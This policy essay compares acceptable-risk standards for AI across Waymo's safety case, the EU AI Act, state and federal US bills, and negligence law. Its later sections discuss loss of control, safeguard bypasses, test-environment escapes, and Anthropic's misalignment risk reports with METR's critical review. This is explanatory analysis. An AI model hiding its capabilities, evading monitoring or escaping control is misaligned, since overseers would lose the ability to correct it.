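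Favarò and colleagues reply that choosing between average outcomes and good behavior in individual events is a "false choice", because a developer needs evidence of both. Their criteria therefore include road rules and interactions with pedestrians, and they say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Under the draft British principles, developers should similarly avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

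This is a good answer to the objection in principle, but a company can have the right criteria and still miss a fault. The software release that led to the school-bus recall came out three months after Waymo published criteria that included obeying traffic laws. Without the targets, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo set them too low or its tests missed the problem.

Delaying release until the cars behave well in every situation can also lead to more harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That finding supports releasing the cars, but it does not justify leaving a fault that the company could cheaply fix. Regulators can use the fleet's average safety to decide whether it should be on the road, and still require a repair when the cars handle one situation badly.

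### Why the comparison works for driving

The human benchmark is useful for cars because a person and a driving system do the same task on the same streets. A general-purpose AI model does thousands of tasks, and some have no good human equivalent. A regulator might compare a chatbot's medical advice with a nurse's, but no ordinary worker does anything comparable to hundreds of AI agents attacking a computer network together. Developers of frontier models often use marginal risk instead, which is the risk a model adds compared with the tools people already have.

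Driving also produces frequent minor crashes, which provide evidence about serious ones because the same failures, such as braking late or misjudging a gap, can cause both. A chatbot makes frequent minor mistakes too, but how often it gets history questions wrong is almost no evidence of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

The comparison also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo publishes the miles its vehicles drive, and governments estimate the miles everyone else drives. AI developers can count conversations and completed tasks, but those counts are much less useful when one conversation is about a recipe and the next gives an agent control of a company's servers. The benchmark would transfer best to a model with one narrow job, such as sorting calls to a medical advice line. A health service could count the calls and compare the model's mistakes with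 those of its nurses.

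## Acceptable-risk standards in AI laws and bills

Britain could use a careful human driver as the standard in its vehicle law, but legislators regulating AI in general have no similar comparison. They have relied on words such as "acceptable" and "unreasonable", on numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, and on limits that developers choose for themselves. Several of their texts specify how severe a disaster must be to count, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability.

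### What Europe's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams and controlling medical devices. Under Article 9, the company that provides a high-risk system must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them.

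Article 9(5) requires the company to reduce each risk through design "as far as technically feasible", add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give the businesses that use the system the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". A company could therefore do everything technically possible and still have to keep its system off the market. Teichmann reads the provision the same way in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*.

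Article 9(5) does not specify who decides whether a residual risk is acceptable. In practice the company decides first, because it certifies its own system for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. An independent body also checks some products, including many medical devices. National regulators can later ask the company to show that it complied, so the burden of proof is on the company. A regulator that is not satisfied can have the system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can also demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

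These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and exam grading, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Where a company may stop

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that nobody could meet this requirement, because a company can always add another test or safeguard and the draft did not allow companies to stop because of cost.

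They based their argument on European medical device law, which also uses the phrase "as far as possible". The international standard for managing device risks had treated the phrase much like ALARP, the British duty to reduce risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standards body later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The organizations that certify devices complained that the change left them unsure where risk reduction should end. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies kept weighing costs but now had a reason to hide it, much like an American manufacturer that decides a written figure would look bad to a jury.

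No company can reduce risk forever, so it needs a standard for when to stop. In device regulation that standard has been the "state of the art", which mostly means current good practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino worried that this would leave a public decision to standards committees and large technology companies. They cited Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. They conceded that Google may have been too cautious before, but argued that commercial rivalry was a poor reason to accept a different level of risk.

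They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have let a company weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness it caused. For example, lowering the power of an electric surgical tool makes it less dangerous, but below a certain level the tool no longer works. The final Act adopted only some of Parliament's wording.

| Text | How far to reduce risk | Test for the remaining risk |
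|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

The word "reasonably" was dropped from the test. Parliament also wanted companies to involve experts and outside groups where relevant, but that idea appears only in the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation without creating a duty. Article 9 still contains other softening words. It covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it requires only "appropriate and targeted" measures.

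The choice of reading could greatly affect which safeguards the law requires. Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Two safeguards would each prevent €1 million of harm, but one would cost €2 million and the other €50 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require neither. ALARP, with a factor of three, would require only the €2 million safeguard. A literal reading of "technically feasible" would require both.

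Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because it can require more spending when the possible harm is worse. Teichmann argues that the final Act already works this way, and that companies must reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This reading avoids the problem with medical devices, and the EU's Court of Justice has already rejected one challenge to the British duty. But "grossly disproportionate" appears nowhere in Article 9, and legislators dropped the word that would have best supported this reading. A company that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard would struggle to defend that choice under any reading, but it's not yet clear whether a company may leave out a very expensive one.

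Teichmann also compares the Act's categories to the three bands used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, placing banned uses in the unacceptable band and high-risk uses in the middle one. The resemblance is loose because the British bands depend on a person's estimated chance of dying each year, while the Act's categories depend on the type of use. The Act therefore imposes heavier duties on a carefully built exam grader than on a badly built chatbot that hurts more people.

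### Measuring harm to rights

A European standard on AI risk management is meant to make Article 9 more concrete. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it has met the requirements it covers. According to Prinzie's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, the draft covers a system from design to retirement, with particular attention to vulnerable people.

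The draft does not explain how to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, which is where guidance on Article 9 is most needed. Many methods exist for risks of injury, but Prinzie found none for risks to fundamental rights and asked other specialists to suggest one. The reply sensibly recommended combining technical, legal and ethical assessments and consulting the people affected, but it did not provide a limit on acceptable risk.

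Prinzie's example is software that wrongly keeps a student out of a course. If admissions staff wrongly reject 4 percent of qualified applicants and the software wrongly rejects 2 percent, the software is clearly better by the human benchmark. But Prinzie points out that a system's benefits typically cannot make up for violating someone's right to education, and the software's mistakes might fall mostly on one ethnic group. A regulator can add up injuries from different causes much more easily than it can offset one student's lost place against another's correct admission.

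### Limits that developers choose

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, calls for each developer to set its own.

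A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may also use estimates of the risk itself. Tiers defined by what a model can do are capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger set safeguards and are used in place of a measurement of the risk. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

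Suppose a developer's top tier for biological risk covers models that can guide a novice through making a known virus, and its testers place a new model just below that tier. Before it can accept the risk, the developer must leave a safety margin, because the testers may have missed some of what the model can do and the safeguards may work less well than expected. It must also justify its choice of tiers. If it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead with the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

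Because each developer chooses its own tiers and margin, two companies could get identical test results, reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code. The main check is the Commission, which since August 2, 2026 has been able to demand information, test models itself, fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

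The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers must show the Commission that they comply with the Act whether or not they sign, and those that do not sign must do so in some other adequate way.

### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

American states first tried to ban unreasonably risky AI models outright. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

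SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable". It listed evidence for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. An earlier version would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but legislators changed this to "reasonable care", the usual term in negligence law. The bill would therefore have applied much the same test as a negligence lawsuit, but before anyone was hurt.

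Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to its coverage rather than to the word "unreasonable". It covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he thought it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, which California had adopted in September in place of the vetoed bill.

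SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm but does not prohibit it. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards for these risks, and then follow it.

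A company can comply with SB 53 while setting lax thresholds, as long as it publishes them honestly and sticks to them, but it breaks the law if it promises strict thresholds and fails to meet them. That gives a cautious company some reason to promise less. But a state can enforce a published promise without first getting agreement on how much AI risk is acceptable, and juries can compare the published frameworks when deciding whether a developer was careless.

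| Law | What the developer must do | Who decides | Who must prove a violation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court | Attorney general | Court orders and damages; for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeats |
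| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court | Attorney general | Court orders; penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeats |
| RAISE Act as amended, effective January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer chooses its thresholds | Attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |
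| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer chooses its thresholds | Attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

### Weighing a model's benefits against catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, defines acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

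Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps someone develop or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition excludes risk from information that people could already get elsewhere, which is a form of marginal-risk test. Other foundation models do not count as an alternative source, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

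Like the risk-utility test for product designs, the FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risk, but it does so for the model as a whole. Suppose a model brings society $100 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it passes easily. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. Negligence law would plainly require that safeguard, yet the model passes without it. In car cases, David Owen warned juries against the same mistake of weighing the product as a whole.

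The bill partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to include widely accepted best practices in their safety frameworks. If most developers adopted the $50 million safeguard, the others might have to adopt it too. The benefit test could also be stricter than negligence law for a dangerous model that is not very useful, because the model could fail the test even if nobody knew how to make it safer.

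Licensed private companies, called independent verification organizations, would do most of the judging. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each verifier would propose its own tests, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether the tests were good enough for the verifier to get a license. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

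Verifiers have a reason to be strict because they could lose their licenses. But developers choose which verifier to hire, and a developer in a hurry would probably prefer a lenient one. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules to limit this, and GAO would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

A model could fail the benefit test and stay on the market. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power to suspend a model only against an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million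 per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, though generally applicable laws would remain in force. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte welcome a single national standard that leaves smaller companies alone. The tech industry group NetChoice warned that the audits in an earlier draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23.

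### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a more familiar standard, a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

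A follow-up report three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), said the commerce secretary could ask a developer to show that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. A duty to produce this evidence on request would be a significant change from an ordinary negligence case, where the injured person has to prove carelessness. Rozen could not immediately establish what would count as "reasonable".

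The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no bill text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. She has also released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (launch covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

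Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. That leaves little time, because bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. President Trump has also suggested that existing law is enough.

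### Shutting a model down

Some proposals focus on emergencies and don't define acceptable risk. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

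Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a statement that no current law guarantees that companies can turn off their most powerful systems. The bill would fill that gap without anyone having to agree on how much risk is reasonable. But officials would still need a rule for when to use the off switch, and CISA would have to write that rule, which Congress had avoided.

Officials have already restricted AI models under export law, which was meant for something else. The law let them act quickly but was poorly suited to the task. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it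 suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make the government go to a judge before suspending a model. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. If they found a catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

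Under the draft bill described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a judge could block a model only if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June. The Next Web later reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part overriding state laws after safety groups objected.

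| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Who must prove it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks | A model that the government considers unsafe | Government, then a court if challenged | Developer may have to show reasonable steps; burden in court unsettled | Block on release |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, then a hearing and the courts | Commerce secretary | Temporary suspension or restriction |
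| Kill-switch bill | An emergency such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | No special rule reported | Shutdown or limits; up to $20 million a day for disobeying |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | Commerce Department | Court order blocking the model |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both put the burden of proof on the government, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterward. The developer is therefore harmed if the suspension was a mistake. Anthropic's draft keeps the model running until a judge has seen the evidence, which exposes the public to any harm the model does in the meantime. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials also need time to gather evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face was over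 before OpenAI knew about it.

### Open words or fixed numbers

Supporters of an open standard argue that nobody knows how to test these models well and that the best methods will change. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also supports the bill, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so Congress should hold verifiers accountable for results and let them improve their methods.

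The weakness of these standards is that, under most of these laws, the developer is the first to interpret them. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and cosigners including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Their concern applies more to SB 53, where the company's own framework is the standard, than to the FRONTIER Act, where the government approves the verifiers' methods.

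A fixed number gives companies and judges more certainty and keeps officials from blocking a model over a minor danger or a political disagreement. One objection is that any cutoff is arbitrary. TechSpot mocked one for apparently treating 49 deaths and $999 million in damage as acceptable.

A more serious problem is that the number leaves out deaths spread across separate incidents, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the harm to come from a single incident. A chatbot could contribute to thousands of separate suicides a year without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. The families could still sue, but the deaths would not be grounds for holding back the model under the catastrophic-risk rules.

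The threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries also describes only the size of the harm, not its probability. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing that much harm and a model with a 1 in 10 million chance both carry some risk of it, and only words such as "material" and "imminent" distinguish them. Britain's guideline on major accidents also uses 50 deaths, but pairs that figure with a maximum frequency. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Under Secretary could try to add a frequency when writing the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but the bill does not require one.

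## Applying the tests to a frontier AI model

Suppose a frontier model has a yearly chance p of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Its developer could halve that chance with a safeguard costing $5 million a year, such as a team that reviews suspicious conversations. One expert puts p at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. The case is hypothetical, but real frontier models also have no record of such disasters that could settle the disagreement.

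### One model, two estimates

If p is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths a year. If a court values each life at $14 million, that benefit is worth $0.7 million a year, and the developer may leave the safeguard out under the Hand formula. If p is 1 in 100, the safeguard would prevent an average of five deaths a year, worth $70 million, and leaving it out would be plainly negligent. Under the formula, omitting the safeguard becomes negligent when p rises above about 1 in 1,400, which is well within the range the experts dispute.

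| Test | If p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Yearly value of the safeguard | $0.7 million | $70 million |
| Negligence balancing | May leave it out | Must add it |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of three | May leave it out | Must add it |
| Yearly risk to each US resident | About 3 in 10 billion | About 3 in 100 million |
| British limit for one member of the public | Far below | Far below |
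| British guideline on multiple deaths, extended to 1,000 | 10 times over | 1,000 times over |

Limits on individual risk are almost useless against this kind of danger. Even if the model were certain to kill 1,000 Americans every year, each of the country's roughly 340 million residents would face a risk of about 3 in a million, far below Britain's limit for the public.

The guideline on multiple deaths gives the opposite result. Its limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number killed, it is 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, and the model's risk exceeds that on either estimate. This extension is only an illustration, and the original limit was for a single industrial site, not a product used nationwide.

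Other regulators' limits vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, while even 1 in a billion is unacceptable under Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels.

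A court applying the Hand formula can weigh both experts' estimates instead of choosing one. Adding the safeguard, which costs $5 million a year, wastes $4.3 million a year if it is worth only $0.7 million, while leaving it out loses $65 million if it is worth $70 million. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if the pessimistic expert is more than about 6 percent likely to be right.

This makes negligence law more useful than the wide range suggests, but it also gives great weight to the most alarming estimate a plaintiff can get into evidence. An expert who put p at 1 in 10 would need only about a 0.6 percent chance of being right. The main check is that the judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable.

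### The same model in a defect or recall case

If the disaster happened, the victims' families could argue that the same model with the safeguard was a reasonable alternative design. The jury would weigh the same costs and benefits as in a negligence case, but it would know that 1,000 people had died and that the safeguard cost $5 million a year.

If jurors could not decide between the experts, the outcome might depend on the state. Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, the families would lose because they would have to prove that leaving out the safeguard made the model unreasonably dangerous. Under *Barker*, the developer would have to justify its design, so it would lose instead.

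The families would also have trouble proving causation. They would have to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the disaster, which means a probability above 50 percent. A safeguard that halves the risk would have had exactly a 50 percent chance of preventing it, so they would need evidence about the disaster itself, such as logs showing that a reviewer would have seen the attacker's conversations.

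Strict liability would avoid the argument over carelessness, but only a developer that could pay the full damages would have the right incentive. The 1,000 deaths would cost $14 billion. A developer with $5 billion would save money by adding the safeguard only when p was above 1 in 500. For any p between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 500, the safeguard would prevent more expected harm than it cost, but the company would lose money by adding it.

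A recall regulator would have even less evidence, because recall cases usually depend on counting failures. If p is 1 in 100, the model has a 99 percent chance of going a year without a disaster and a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. A clean record would therefore do little to show which expert was right.

The regulator would have to count smaller failures, such as escapes from a test environment or successful attempts to bypass the safeguards, and then connect them to the disaster, even though most of these failures might be harmless.

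Under the European recall matrix, the risk level would depend on what counts as one product. If the regulator treats the whole hosted model as one product, a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal disaster is a "serious" risk. If it treats each of 100 million subscriptions as a product, the same disaster has a probability of 1 in 10 billion per product, which is in the lowest probability band.

### Why p is so hard to know

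A developer cannot rely on accident records alone to show that p is below 1 in 1,400. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 4,200 years without a disaster, and the developer would replace the model long before then.

The alternative is to estimate each step that leads to the disaster, as nuclear engineers do. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No assessor would then know what total the company needed.

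But errors multiply too. If each of the five assessors gave a figure 2.5 times too low, the final estimate would be almost 100 times too low, which is as large as the gap between the two experts in the example. The assessors are likely to err in the same direction if they all rely on the same tests of the model.

Neither developers nor governments can estimate the risk well alone. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

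An estimate also covers only the disasters somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, including in 2025 proposals by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues. These methods give developers a more disciplined way to reason, but they cannot supply the missing accident data.

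Loss of control may be the hardest risk to estimate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems may suddenly become much better at improving AI. A yearly estimate of p could therefore be out of date before the year ends.

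### What the model adds

The experts might also disagree because they are measuring different things. If people could cause the same disaster without the model, p should arguably include only the risk the model adds, and estimating that requires a baseline.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people would be 10 in 10,000 in a world without AI. Existing models have raised it to 30 in 10,000, and a new model that can do everything they can, and slightly more, would raise it to 31. The new model adds 1 in 10,000 compared with today's world, so its developer may leave out the $5 million safeguard. If the baseline is instead a world without AI, the model adds 21 in 10,000 and the developer would have to include the safeguard.

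The case for using today's world as the baseline is that withholding one model does little good if attackers can use another. Negligence law compares what would happen with and without a precaution, so it would be odd to credit a safeguard with preventing attacks that would happen anyway. The case against is that every developer can make the same argument. Measured this way, each model adds very little risk, even though the models together have tripled it.

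Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Each could behave recklessly because it thought the others would. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because it does not treat other foundation models as an alternative source of dangerous information.

A sensible compromise would be to compare against today's world when judging whether a safeguard is worthwhile, and against a fixed baseline when limiting how much risk a model may add. If the limit were 1 in 2,000 and the baseline moved after every release, five models could each add 1 in 2,500 and pass, but together raise the risk by 1 in 500. A fixed baseline would count these increases together, although somebody would have to update it as society's defenses changed.

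Koessler and colleagues also warn against expressing marginal risk as a percentage, since a 5 percent increase in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent increase in shark attack deaths. They would count the total risk for a danger that AI itself creates, such as losing control of a model.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic assesses both its absolute risk and the risk it adds given what other developers are doing. Assessing both is more informative than assessing only one, but a court would still have to decide which one the law refers to.

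### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold would fix the highest acceptable value of p before anyone estimated it for a particular model. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. The threshold is defined in terms of the harm the public cares about, and it uses the same units for every danger, so a company would not spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a worse biological risk. A company would also find it harder to decide that its estimate is acceptable after seeing it, but could still look for cheaper ways to get below the limit.

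Koessler and colleagues' main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. A company that needs a low estimate can exploit that uncertainty to make a convenient answer look scientific. General-purpose models also have so many uses that a regulator would have to decide which effects the developer should answer for. They think a risk threshold makes most sense for a single event that causes great harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

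Deciding how much benefit could justify one death is also hard. Maritime regulators calculated a figure from airline revenue and fatalities. The same calculation would work badly for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are much easier to test. A company can test a thousand times in a week whether a model will help a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but it cannot wait centuries to see how often attacks occur. However, capability is only part of the risk, because p also depends on who can use the model. It could be far higher for a model freely available to anyone than for an equally capable one limited to 500 vetted scientists.

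Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a disaster, not how likely one was. The resulting threshold can be too strict if few people want to use the ability for harm or if society is well defended, and too loose if the company overlooks how many people will have access.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help choose the capability threshold. If the acceptable risk were 1 in 100,000, a developer would work out which abilities could push the probability of harm above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer would then test for those abilities before release. Because the calculation would depend on uncertain estimates, Koessler and colleagues would not use it alone to set the threshold.

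A company can also change the thresholds it sets for itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions of its thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that the company had also abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests become outdated, but a threshold the company can change at any time is a weak limit.

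### What a low-risk case looks like

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report is one of the most detailed attempts to show that a frontier developer's risk is low. Its argument about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) has eight main claims. They include that the models probably cannot hide strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

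Most of the claims use words instead of numbers, so they can't decide a case that depends on p. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of stopping the harm, which makes the chance of failure 1 in 2,500. Another might accept the 60 percent but take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20, which makes it 1 in 50. Based on those two claims alone, the first reader would let the developer in the example leave out the safeguard, and the second would not.

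The overall ratings are also in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating for misalignment had risen to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings don't show whether p had doubled or become 50 times larger.

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were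 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A low risk rating is fragile if it depends mainly on the model's limited capabilities. A car with weak brakes may be safe if it can't go faster than ten miles an hour, but a stronger engine will change that. Developers are trying to make each new model more capable, so the low rating will become harder to justify unless the safeguards improve.

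Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert in a lawsuit could therefore overestimate the monitoring if the court did not order the company to disclose those examples.

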